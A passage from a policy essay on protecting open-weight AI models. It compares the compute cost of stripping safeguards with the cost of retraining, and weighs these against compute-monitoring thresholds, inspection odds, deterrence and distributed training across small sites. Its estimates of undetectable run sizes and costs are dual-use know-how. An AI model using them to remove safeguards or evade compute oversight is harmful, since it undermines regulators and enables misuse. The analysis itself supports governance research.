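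The same trend would eventually bring the smaller runs that matter to the loophole below even the MIRI agreement's thresholds. A rebuild that takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP today would need less than 10²² FLOP after about 3.9 years if training methods improved threefold each year, and after about 2.4 years if they improved sixfold. Scher and colleagues recognise that even ordinary home computers would eventually become a concern, so they propose banning research into better training methods as well. A government whose only aim was to stop people from copying existing models would find that ban much harder to justify.

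A training threshold also leaves out the computation used to run a model after training. Many recent models often do better when they can work on a problem for longer before answering. An attacker might therefore train a weaker model, in a run too small to report, and make up some of the difference by running it for longer. This can't supply facts that the model never learned, but it could help the model plan or fix mistakes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that experts disagree about whether thresholds should include this computation. Including it would be awkward because a developer can't know before training how much people will use the model.

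Some companies now propose limits based on other measures. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested using pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before any later training. Such a limit would account for better methods, since a more efficient run reaches the same loss with less computation. Kaplan objects that pretraining loss ignores reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of ability. Anthropic would prefer to combine several measures, including tests of the finished model and of its ability to escape monitoring.

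These measures may well suit agreements between leading companies willing to share their results. They are much less useful against a secret rebuild, because outsiders can't measure a model's loss or test its abilities without access to the model. But outsiders have some chance of finding the chips and electricity that computation requires.

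## When does each policy depend on the other?

Tamper-resistant weights and compute monitoring depend on each other for some attackers and AI models, but not all. A simple decision rule identifies these cases by combining the removal cost and the rebuild cost with the attacker's budget and the detection limit. None of the works discussed so far contains this rule.

### The attacker's choice

Suppose an attacker wants a dangerous ability that a published model's safeguards block. Removing the safeguards takes R FLOP, and training an equivalent model from scratch takes S. The attacker can use up to B FLOP, and inspectors would probably notice any undeclared run larger than D. The attacker takes the route that needs less compute if it is within B and below D, and otherwise gives up.

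Anyone who holds the weights can reset them and start again, so R is never greater than S. Rebuilding is therefore never the cheaper route, and the attacker gives up only if

R > min(B, D)

This condition means that removing the safeguard must take more compute than the attacker has, or more than the attacker can use without being detected. S doesn't appear in the condition, but it limits how far a developer can raise R. If S is below both B and D, the attacker can rebuild the model without being detected, and no safeguard helps.

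The table shows who obtains the ability in each of the four cases. "High" means that removal costs nearly as much as a rebuild.

| Removal cost | No effective monitoring | Inspectors would notice a rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Anyone who can afford a short fine-tuning run | The same people, because the fine-tuning is too small to notice |
| High | Anyone who can afford a rebuild | Only people who can afford a rebuild and escape detection |

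If the removal cost is low, monitoring doesn't affect who can misuse a published model. It may still stop people from training new and more capable models, which is the main purpose of most proposals. If the removal cost is high and nobody is monitoring, whether an attacker can misuse the model depends entirely on whether they can afford the removal. A well-funded attacker faces a real obstacle only if both policies are in place and D is below R. Monitoring that detects rebuilds isn't enough if removal takes a much smaller training run.

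The rule counts only computation, so it leaves out the cost of finding data, which O'Brien and colleagues expect to be the bigger obstacle. That cost can stop an attacker with little money, but it doesn't make the training run any larger, so it doesn't help inspectors find an attacker who can afford the data.

### A model that takes six weeks to rebuild

The attack on the filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens, or 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and did not fully undo the filter. Training on every document the filter removed would take about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, so R probably lies between these two figures.

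For one of these 6.9-billion-parameter models, the rule of thumb puts S at about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, while O'Brien and colleagues count 3.1 × 10²². Their figure is higher because their chips saved memory by repeating some calculations instead of storing the results, which raised the multiplier from 6 to about 8.3. A rebuild would take about the same time by either figure. Sixteen H100s working at 40% of their rated speed would perform 2.3 × 10²² FLOP in six weeks, and the team's estimate of 15,632 chip-hours comes to 41 days on 16 chips.

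Sixteen H100s is also the largest cluster that MIRI's draft agreement would leave unregistered. The rebuild would use 2.3 times that agreement's approval threshold of 10²² FLOP but fall below the EU's and California's thresholds. Removal would fall below all three thresholds, even if the attacker trained on all the data the filter took out.

If inspectors could somehow detect every training run above 10²² FLOP, they would catch the rebuild, but the attacker would strip the safeguard from the published model instead. To prevent that, removal would have to take at least 44% as much compute as the rebuild, and with the filter it takes at most 8%. If inspectors could detect only runs above 10²³ FLOP, no safeguard would be enough, because they would miss the rebuild.

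Real inspectors might do much worse than that. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates the number of site visits needed to find hidden AI chips in the United States. Parshall thinks that even with 30,000 inspections a year, inspectors could miss a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 400 times the size of this rebuild. The main obstacle to rebuilding a model this small is the $44,000 cost of renting the chips.

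### A model the size of Llama 3.1-405B

The numbers look better for a large model. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, was the largest open model by training compute when *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examined how developers might evade limits on training. Renting H100s for a run of that size would cost about $72 million at October's price.

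Suppose a developer trained a model of this size on filtered data. The attack on the smaller model used about 1/1,800 of that model's training compute. The same fraction for the larger model would be 2.1 × 10²² FLOP, roughly the compute needed to rebuild the smaller model from scratch. An attack of that size would need approval under the MIRI agreement but would be well below the agreement's limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training.

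Nobody has measured this fraction at 405 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues leave the effect of model size to future work. Holding the fraction constant assumes that the attacker needs about 8.6 billion tokens for the larger model instead of 305 million. If 305 million tokens were enough for both models, attacking the larger one would take 7.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/51,000 of its training compute. It would cost about $1,400, or less if larger models need fewer examples.

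| Run | 6.9 billion parameters (FLOP) | 405 billion parameters (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack with 305 million tokens | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 7.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Attack with 1/1,800 of training compute | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 × 10²² |
| Training on all the removed documents | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 2.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Rebuild | 2.3 × 10²² | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

The third row assumes that the filter removes the same share of text from both models' training data. For the larger model, the highest figure for removal is almost 4,000 times the lowest. The lowest is below every threshold in existing or proposed rules, while the highest is 29 times the MIRI agreement's limit on further training. Whether monitoring could protect a large open-weight model depends heavily on where in this range the true figure lies.

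The rebuild would exceed the EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ FLOP, and the matching thresholds in the latest American bills. But it would use less than half the computation needed to reach California's current threshold.

### Resistance without monitoring

Even without monitoring, tamper resistance can stop the many attackers who can't afford to train a replacement model. Someone with $10,000 can't rebuild a model that costs $72 million, whether or not anyone is watching. If a safeguard raised the cost of removing it from $1,400 to $1 million, it would stop that person without inspections. Rosati and colleagues leave training from scratch out of their analysis, but the omission doesn't matter for attackers like that.

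How many people the conclusion does apply to depends on the model. Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into four groups:

- ordinary users, who rely on tools and tricks that others have published;
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on a single server;
- professional teams, which have the engineers for full fine-tuning and larger changes;
- well-resourced actors, whose money, data and computing power match those of a model's developer.

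Only well-resourced actors could expect to rebuild a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B. But a skilled developer with the necessary data and one server of eight H100s could pretrain the 6.9-billion-parameter model in 12 weeks. Without monitoring, three of the four groups could still rebuild the small model, even if its safeguard were perfect.

But if one person pays to strip a model's safeguards or rebuild the model, and then publishes the result, nobody else has to pay. The budget that matters is therefore the largest one among people willing to do the work and share the model.

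This only partly weakens the case for resistance without monitoring, because fewer people should be willing to share a model without safeguards if it costs more to make. Hobbyists already post thousands of these models, and an afternoon of fine-tuning costs them almost nothing. Few people would spend $1 million removing a model's safeguards to give it away, and even fewer would spend $72 million rebuilding one.

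Tamper-resistant weights can't stop attackers who can afford to train an equivalent model themselves. A state with 10,000 H100s could train a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B in under four months, so even a perfect safeguard would only delay it and make it spend a sum that many governments could easily find. Developers can't do much about this. O'Brien and colleagues note that the risk from an open-weight model depends partly on the resources and goals of people its developer doesn't control, so safeguards in the model may not be enough.

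### Monitoring without resistance

The converse claim, that monitoring can't protect published weights unless they resist tampering, is stronger. Monitoring protects them only if removing their safeguards takes more computation than the detection limit, and at present it usually takes far less. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training for less than $0.20.

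The next table shows how much compute removal would have to use to be detected, as a share of the compute needed for a rebuild. Each share is the detection limit divided by the rebuild compute. The table covers four models and four possible detection limits. "Impossible" means that even a rebuild would go unnoticed.

| Model to protect | Rebuild (FLOP) | Limit 10²² | Limit 10²³ | Limit 10²⁴ | Limit 10²⁵ |
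|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text model, 6.9 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² | 44% | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Text model, 8 billion parameters | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.4% | 14% | Impossible | Impossible |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 × 10²⁴ | 0.2% | 2% | 20% | Impossible |
| Size of Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 0.03% | 0.3% | 2.6% | 26% |

For comparison, undoing the filter on the largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues tested took between 0.25% and 0.4% of its pretraining compute. If a safeguard on gpt-oss-120b took the same share to undo, monitoring could protect that model with a detection limit of 10²² FLOP but not with one of 10²³. For each of the three larger models, a safeguard that took 8% to undo, the most that filtering seems likely to achieve, would allow a limit ten times higher than one that took 0.8%. With a limit of 10²⁵, even 8% would be too little to protect any model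 in the table.

This also means that a safeguard can improve a great deal without affecting a rich attacker. Suppose the detection limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and a developer improves the largest model's safeguard, raising the compute needed to remove it from 10²⁰ to 10²³ FLOP. Removal now costs a thousand times as much, about $190,000, which will deter many people. An attacker with $72 million can still pay for it and go undetected. The safeguard starts to matter against that attacker only when removal takes more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

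The same applies to the MIRI agreement's limits on further training. To benefit from those limits, a developer would have to ensure that removal takes more than a specific amount of training, instead of just making it as hard as possible.

### How likely does detection have to be?

So far, the detection limit has been a sharp line, but in practice a run of any size has some chance of detection. Parshall uses a condition from a textbook on verification by Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty to work out when a rational person would take that chance. Evasion pays if

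P(caught) × penalty < (1 − P(caught)) × gain

which rearranges to

P(caught) < gain / (gain + penalty)

Suppose a company would gain $1 million by hiding a training run and would lose $19 million in fines and cancelled contracts if inspectors found it. Hiding the run is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below 1/(1 + 19), or 5%, so inspectors don't have to be very good to deter the company. If a government valued a secret model at 19 times what it would lose from sanctions, the threshold would rise to 19/(19 + 1), and inspectors would have to catch 95% of such runs to deter it.

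The detection limit therefore differs from one attacker to another. A cautious company may not attempt a run that has a one-in-ten chance of being found, while a determined government might attempt one that has a nine-in-ten chance. Deterrence depends on the attacker's own estimate of these odds, so even capable inspectors won't deter attackers who don't know about them.

Parshall calculates that raising the chance of detection from 95% to 99% takes only about 1.4 times as many inspections. A 99% chance would deter an attacker whose gain was up to 99 times the penalty. But the calculation is for large runs spread over many sites, where finding any one site exposes the whole operation, so it doesn't cover the six-week rebuild, which needs only one site.

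Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to hide the power use of 16 H100s. Inspectors who visited 30,000 of these sites a year at random would reach about 1.5% of the total in six weeks. For a 1.5% chance of detection to deter an attacker, the penalty would have to be about 67 times the gain. Even if inspectors found the chips, they would still have to prove what the chips had been doing, because the MIRI agreement lets anyone own 16 without registering them.

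Small rebuilds are also harder to detect because they take less time. Rahman points out that the chance of detection grows as a run goes on, which pushes evaders towards shorter runs. If inspectors had a 5% chance of finding a project each month, they would find 71% of two-year projects but only 7% of six-week ones. Finding the chips later might lead to an arrest, but by then the attacker would have the weights and could have copied them anywhere.

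The condition fits companies and governments fairly well because they have a lot to lose. It fits people bent on mass harm much less well. Some of them expect to die in the attack or spend the rest of their lives in prison, so the threat of punishment adds little. If the added penalty is close to zero, even a high chance of detection is unlikely to deter evasion.

Capture would still prevent such people from attacking in some other way. Suppose they value an attack with the model's help at 100 and an attack without it at 40, and capture would prevent both. If P is the chance of capture, trying to build the model is worth 100 × (1 − P), which is more than 40 only if P is below 60%. A high enough chance of detection could therefore persuade them not to train a model, but they would carry out the other attack instead. This is an improvement only to the extent that the other attack does less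 harm.

People whom inspectors can't deter have to be stopped by a lack of money or caught before the run ends. Few terrorist groups could spend the $72 million on chips needed for a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B, and the governments and companies that could are the attackers most likely to respond to the threat of punishment. Rebuilding the 6.9-billion-parameter model costs only $44,000, so people who don't care about punishment can afford it, and they would probably finish before anyone found them.

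### A detection limit that has to keep falling

Monitoring helps against a rich attacker only if its detection limit stays below the compute needed to remove a model's safeguards, and therefore below the compute needed to rebuild the model. The compute needed to rebuild it falls as training methods improve. If methods improve threefold a year, a model that takes 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ FLOP after 3.3 years and 10²² FLOP after 7.5 years. If they improve sixfold a year, it would reach those levels after 2.0 and 4.6 years.

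The cost of removing a safeguard may fall more slowly than the cost of rebuilding the model. If removal now costs a thirteenth as much as rebuilding, and the removal cost stays constant while the rebuild cost falls threefold each year, the two would be equal in 2.3 years. After that, training from scratch would be cheaper, and strengthening the safeguard would achieve nothing.

Slower progress in training methods would help a great deal. Rahman assumes that the MIRI agreement's ban on research into better methods would work only partly, and that methods would still improve by 50% a year. At that rate, the compute needed for the rebuild would take about 20 years to fall to 10²² FLOP. This is the best argument for including such a ban in a scheme to protect published weights.

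Without a ban, monitoring would soon extend to ordinary research. Scher and colleagues calculate that if methods improve threefold each year, the smallest cluster an authority has to monitor shrinks threefold each year. Starting from 16 H100s, it would be below a single H100 after two and a half years. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

Some safety research is already large enough that the MIRI agreement would cover it. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several versions of their 6.9-billion-parameter model on a cluster of 128 H100s, under a computing contract worth $476,000. The agreement would have required them to register the cluster and get approval for each full run. An authority able to catch someone secretly rebuilding their model would also have to deal with every university and small company openly doing work of the same size.

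An authority could eventually stop trying to detect ever smaller runs. Tse and colleagues argue that how much ability is too dangerous to release depends partly on how well society can withstand its misuse. If companies that make DNA to order had to check every order for dangerous sequences, for example, a model that helped people design such sequences would be less of a threat. The detection limit would then have to fall with the rebuild cost of a dangerous model only until such defences were in place.

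## Could a rebuild be spread over many small sites?

A rule that makes owners register large clusters would miss a rebuild that runs on many small ones. Such a rebuild used to be impractical because chips training the same model had to exchange huge amounts of data over very fast cables. Distributed training, in which chips at separate sites train one model by exchanging updates over a network, now needs far less communication. An attacker could probably spread a run of about 10²⁴ FLOP over small sites for a few million dollars, but the cost rises steeply for larger runs.

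### Why large runs stay in one place

Most large runs train many copies of the model at once. Each group of chips holds one copy and computes a gradient from its own share of the data. After every step, the groups average their gradients and apply the same update to every copy, so the copies stay identical. To compute the average, each group has to send and receive a number for every weight.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long these exchanges would take over a typical home connection, which uploads about 60 megabits a second. For DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, each exchange would take 8 days. Training took about 235,000 steps, so the whole run would last 5,000 years. The 8-billion-parameter example would need about 2.4 hours per exchange. Training it on 15 trillion tokens, at 15 million per step, would take a million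 steps, and the exchanges alone would last 270 years. Over the 400-gigabit connections common in data centres, each exchange for this smaller model would take little more than a second.

Distance causes further delays. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, explains in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that every extra connection along the route adds a fixed delay, and that light in a fibre-optic cable travels at two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. One slow or broken chip can also hold up all the others, and technicians can repair chips faster when all the chips are in one building.

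### How DiLoCo works

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, in 2023. It lets the copies differ for a while. Every site starts a round with the same weights and trains its own copy on its own data for H steps without contacting the others. The sites then compare how far their weights have moved and compute the average

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

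where M is the number of sites, θ_start is the weights at the start of the round, and θ_m is the weights at site m after H steps. DiLoCo treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to take one large training step from θ_start. All the sites then begin the next round from the result.

Suppose a weight starts at 1.00, and one site lowers it to 0.90 and another to 0.94. Then Δ is 0.08, and simple averaging would give both sites 0.92. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds. If those rounds also lowered the weight, the new value will be somewhat below 0.92. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that momentum produces a much better model than simple averaging.

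The DiLoCo researchers found that H could be as high as 500 with only a small loss of performance. In the 8-billion-parameter example, an H of 500 would cut the time spent on exchanges from 270 years to about 200 days. Sending each number with 4 bits instead of 32 would cut that to about 25 days.

Later versions of DiLoCo reduce waiting further. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model one part at a time while training continues. Decoupled DiLoCo lets sites train without waiting for each other. A central program combines the updates that have arrived, giving more weight to sites that have processed more data. A site that falls behind rejoins when it can.

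### Where efficiency is lost

Spreading a run out still wastes some computation, mainly because the copies of the model drift apart. In Rahman's example, two copies descend into parallel valleys of the loss, and the average of their positions may be on the hill between them. The problem gets worse with more sites. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase did the same, a run on 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a run at one site. The effect seems to be smaller for larger models.

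Memory also limits small sites. Each site normally has to hold a whole copy of the model, so the model must be fairly small. The owner can keep training it on more text, but beyond some point a larger model would have made better use of the computation. The owner could instead split the model, with some layers at each site. The sites would then have to exchange intermediate results for every batch of text, and compressing those results can harm the model.

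By comparison, compressing the updates sent between whole copies of the model causes only a small loss, which Rahman puts at about 1% even when the sites send 150 times less data.

### One owner or many contributors

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that policy discussions often confuse. It uses "distributed" for a run that one organisation coordinates across distant sites, and "decentralised" for one in which a community pools its machines with no central body in charge. Both use the same technical methods but raise different problems for an authority.

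Large companies already train across several sites, mostly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Kryś and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples. NVIDIA has trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, at over 96% of the single-site speed. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* considers a single run across sites that together draw 10 gigawatts.

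None of these sites is small. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a leading model, even across several locations, so governments could easily watch them. That is a good answer to worries about leading models, but it doesn't show that governments could easily monitor a rebuild, which may need a thousandth of the computation.

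Decentralised projects have to recruit contributors, so they are not secret. They usually aim to publish an open model that nobody controls, and if that model had no safeguards, an attacker could use it instead of rebuilding one. Kryś and colleagues think these projects could matter most if the companies that now publish weights stop doing so. An authority that wanted to stop a decentralised run might find nobody to hold responsible, although no project had become fully decentralised when Kryś and colleagues wrote.

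An attacker who wants to rebuild a model in secret would more likely own or control all the sites. Public projects are still useful evidence of how well the methods work over ordinary connections.

### What has worked so far

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes the largest completed run of this kind. The model has 72.7 billion parameters and took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. On average, about 17 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. They trained for 20 minutes at a time and then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds, so the chips were training about 94.5% of the time. Their connections were no faster than 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads.

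Anyone with suitable chips could join and earn rewards paid through a blockchain, so the project needed protection against cheats. A program tested whether a sample of the updates improved the model's predictions, then ranked participants by the results. It also reduced unusually large updates so that no single participant could dominate the average.

The table compares Covenant-72B with two earlier internet runs and two models trained in ordinary data centres. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. The FLOP figures come from the rule of thumb.

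| Model | Where it trained | Parameters | Training FLOP | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 |
| K2 | Data centre | 65 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B did slightly better than the two conventional models on this test, though it did worse than both on some others. The comparison doesn't rule out that spreading the run hurt performance, because the models learned from different data. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and developers have since become better at choosing training text. Jack Clark writes in *ImportAI 449* that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026".

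An outdated model may still be enough for an attacker. Training Covenant-72B took 21 times as much computation as the 6.9-billion-parameter model from O'Brien and colleagues, and two-thirds as much as the 8-billion-parameter example. Doing the computation for Covenant-72B in one data centre would cost about $900,000 at October's rental price for H100s.

Each participant needed at least eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips, equal to about 18 H100s by rated speed, which is just above the MIRI agreement's registration threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. INTELLECT-1, from the start-up Prime Intellect, is a closer precedent. Its training used up to 14 machines with eight H100s each and took 6 × 10²² FLOP, six times the level at which the agreement would require approval. It scored lower on MMLU than a smaller LLaMA-2 model, but Epoch AI rated its overall ability as similar to that of another model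 of the time trained with about as much computation.

Google DeepMind has made the fairest comparisons, because it trained the same models on the same data both conventionally and on separate groups of chips. In one test, Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. With no hardware failures, it averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks when they divided the chips into eight groups and 70.1% when they trained it conventionally. They found similarly small differences with models of up to 9 billion parameters.

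In a simulation of frequent failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips, separate groups of chips did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Chips of different generations and speeds could train together without making the model worse, so old chips can contribute to a run.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a summary of the work, reports that Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have over the same connections. Those connections carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which is ordinary for data centres but much faster than most home internet.

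### Larger models, but not larger runs

Some projects since March have involved more parameters than Covenant-72B, but none seems to have completed a larger run. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes training a 100-billion-parameter model split across single chips in five American data centres. Training ran at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place. The team stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money, having used about 1/700 of the computation used to train Covenant-72B. At Orion's average speed of 9,000 tokens a second, it would take almost four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B did, even without pauses to combine the weights.

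0G, a company that sells decentralised computing, says it tested a 107-billion-parameter model in June 2025, so Orion was not the first test above 100 billion parameters either. TAO Daily, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the project that took over Covenant's network had announced plans for a trillion-parameter model, but later described the project as working on one with 24 billion.

Some technical problems also remain. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a 2026 conference paper, says DiLoCo's exchanges still need a lot of bandwidth and work poorly when there are slow machines or temporary failures. The paper's remedy worked on models of up to about a billion parameters.

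Developers who have a choice still prefer to keep their chips together. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes a gigawatt-scale cluster that Meta is building. Prime Intellect trained its later model INTELLECT-3 in a conventional setting. Even a charity can use a large cluster if it has a wealthy enough donor. According to *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026), a foundation set up by NVIDIA's chief executive and his wife donated the computation for the run. By the rule of thumb, that run comes to about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B.

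### Can contributors gather enough chips?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while the largest conventional runs had recently grown fivefold a year. The decentralised runs were still about a thousand times smaller, but would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued.

Epoch AI doubts that this will happen before 2030. It thinks developers can solve the communication problem but will struggle to gather enough chips. For comparison, it looks at Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, the project performed 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that speed, a network could complete a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network suggests a higher limit. Its equipment is worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could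 support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Growth in the computation used for decentralised training may already have slowed. The INTELLECT-1 report came out in December 2024, and Covenant-72B followed 15 months later with eight times the computation, or about a fivefold increase per year. Two runs are not enough to establish a trend, but if fivefold growth continued from March 2026, a decentralised run would match Llama 3.1-405B's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2028. At twentyfold growth per year, that would happen in the second half of 2027.

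The Epoch AI forecast is less reassuring here because someone rebuilding a published model does not need to catch up with the leading companies. The Folding@home figure is about half the compute used to train Llama 3.1-405B and four times that used to train OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Epoch AI concludes that if enforcement depends on training being done in large data centres, decentralised projects limit the size of model that regulation can affect.

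### The cost of staying below the registration threshold

Rahman addresses the from-scratch loophole more directly, asking whether a well-funded developer could train a model like Llama 3.1-405B if every site had to stay below 16 H100-equivalents. The simulation assumes a modest internet connection of 100 megabits a second, an authority actively looking for such runs, and up to two years of training.

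The simulation starts with the total number of operations the chips would perform and reduces it twice:

single-site equivalent = total FLOP × η

quality-adjusted compute = single-site equivalent × χ

Here η is the fraction of the work that remains useful after losses from drift and compression, and χ is a penalty factor for training a model too small for the amount of text. A run's quality-adjusted compute is therefore the size of a well-planned run in one data centre that would produce an equally good model.

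The table gives the cheapest hardware that reaches each single-site equivalent. The costs cover chips, servers and network equipment, but not buildings, electricity, staff or data.

| Single-site equivalent (FLOP) | Comparable model | Hardware cost | Quality-adjusted compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | None given | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3 | $6.3 million | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
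| 10²⁵ | None given | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Llama 3.1-405B | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | None given | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The round numbers match, in order, the ban in the MIRI agreement, the EU's threshold for systemic risk and California's threshold. The cost rises about 19-fold from the first to the second, while the computation rises tenfold, and the cost rises more than 120-fold from the second to the third. Rahman estimates that the 10²⁵ run costs about three times as much with the chips spread out as with them kept together.

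Judging by the last column, the largest runs would be poor value. For $3.8 billion, a developer could cross California's threshold but would get a model no better than one from a well-planned run with a fifth of the computation. None of these runs would match Llama 3.1-405B by this measure. Rahman chose the hardware to reach a given amount of computation cheaply, so hardware chosen for model quality might do better. Rahman also considers the penalty too harsh when a model is only slightly too small, because small models are cheaper to run. But the model in the $3.8 billion run would be far too small for the amount of text it trained on.

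### How far to trust the estimates

The $1.6 million estimate is the most reliable because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is only about twice the size of Covenant-72B. The 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ runs are about 20 and 200 times the size of Covenant-72B. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model. The simulation extends them to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times more copies. For the largest runs, which split each model between sites, more cautious assumptions about compression would roughly halve the quality-adjusted compute.

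Covenant-72B was a useful check on the simulation because its results came out after Rahman built the first version. The training run compressed its updates about nine times more than Rahman had assumed was possible, with little apparent harm to the model, so Rahman raised the simulation's compression setting to match.

Rahman lists three assumptions in the simulation that favour the evader. One is that the evader has enough good text to avoid repeating any, which for the largest runs means tens of trillions of tokens. Another is that every site finishes its work on time, though Decoupled DiLoCo suggests that delays are manageable.

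The third assumption, that an evader would keep training for up to two years, probably matters most. It comes from a formula for the longest run worth attempting:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three rates are the yearly growth in chip performance per dollar, in the efficiency of training methods, and in spending. A run longer than T would achieve less than one that started later with better chips, better methods and more money. Under the MIRI agreement, Rahman expects yearly growth of 6%, 50% and 3%. Converted to continuous rates, these add up to 0.49, so T is about two years. At today's much faster rates, T is four and a half months.

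An attacker copying an old model has no competitor to beat, and waiting would make the rebuild cheaper. Finishing in six months instead of two years would give inspectors less time, but it would require at least four times as many chips and raise the cost of the 10²⁵ run to more than $120 million. The extra chips would also need more sites, which would lower efficiency further.

Other assumptions make evasion look harder. Rahman generally assumes that efficiency falls faster beyond the tested range, and leaves out future improvements in distributed methods. The estimate also assumes a connection of 100 megabits a second. The hardware for the 10²⁵ run would cost only $13 million at one gigabit a second, but $2.8 billion at 10 megabits.

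### Who could afford it?

The smallest rebuilds, such as the six-week one, don't need several sites. Distributed training makes the most difference for slightly larger runs, such as the 8-billion-parameter example, which would take one unregistered cluster years. A few such clusters working together could finish in months, and the hardware would probably cost no more than Rahman's $1.6 million.

Many companies and some individuals could pay that much, but far fewer have the skill. Cruz reports that the team behind Orion ran about 750 smaller experiments over the preceding year. In Tse and colleagues' terms, a professional team might manage a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, but a skilled developer working alone probably couldn't.

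Evo 2, the DNA model, took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the hardware to rebuild it on small sites would cost between $1.6 million and $6.3 million. The hardware for gpt-oss-120b, which took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would cost between $6.3 million and $31 million. A medium-sized company or almost any government could afford either, and so could a few rich criminal groups. Rebuilding Llama 3.1-405B would cost $441 million or more, which only governments and large companies could afford.

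An authority can also control the hardware, because a rebuild needs so much of it. Kryś and colleagues point out that the new methods change how people can use chips but don't reduce the number they need, so export controls still matter. A spread-out run needs more chips than a conventional one because it wastes some of their computation.

But if small sites did go unnoticed, the detection limit would rise to the largest run that an attacker could afford to spread over them. For an attacker with $31 million to spend on hardware, that limit would be about 10²⁵ FLOP, and no safeguard could then protect gpt-oss-120b. An attacker could instead remove a larger model's safeguards and spread that work over several sites too, since DiLoCo can also fine-tune a model.

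Better training methods would make small sites even more useful, because a smaller run needs fewer sites and wastes less work. If these methods cut the compute needed threefold each year, rebuilding Llama 3.1-405B would take 10²⁴ FLOP after 3.3 years. By Rahman's estimates, the hardware would then cost $1.6 million instead of $441 million, even if chips didn't get any cheaper.

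## How would an undeclared training run be found?

Inspectors could probably find a hidden training run that filled one large data centre or was spread over a hundred small sites. They would be much less likely to find a rebuild on a single small site, because it would use only about as much electricity as 20 homes and may finish within weeks.

### Large data centres

Ten thousand H100s turn about 10 megawatts of electricity into heat. The equipment that removes this heat, which often includes cooling towers, is large enough to see from space. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a 10-megawatt data centre needs only about 2,000 square metres, so a row of towers beside a building of that size looks odd.

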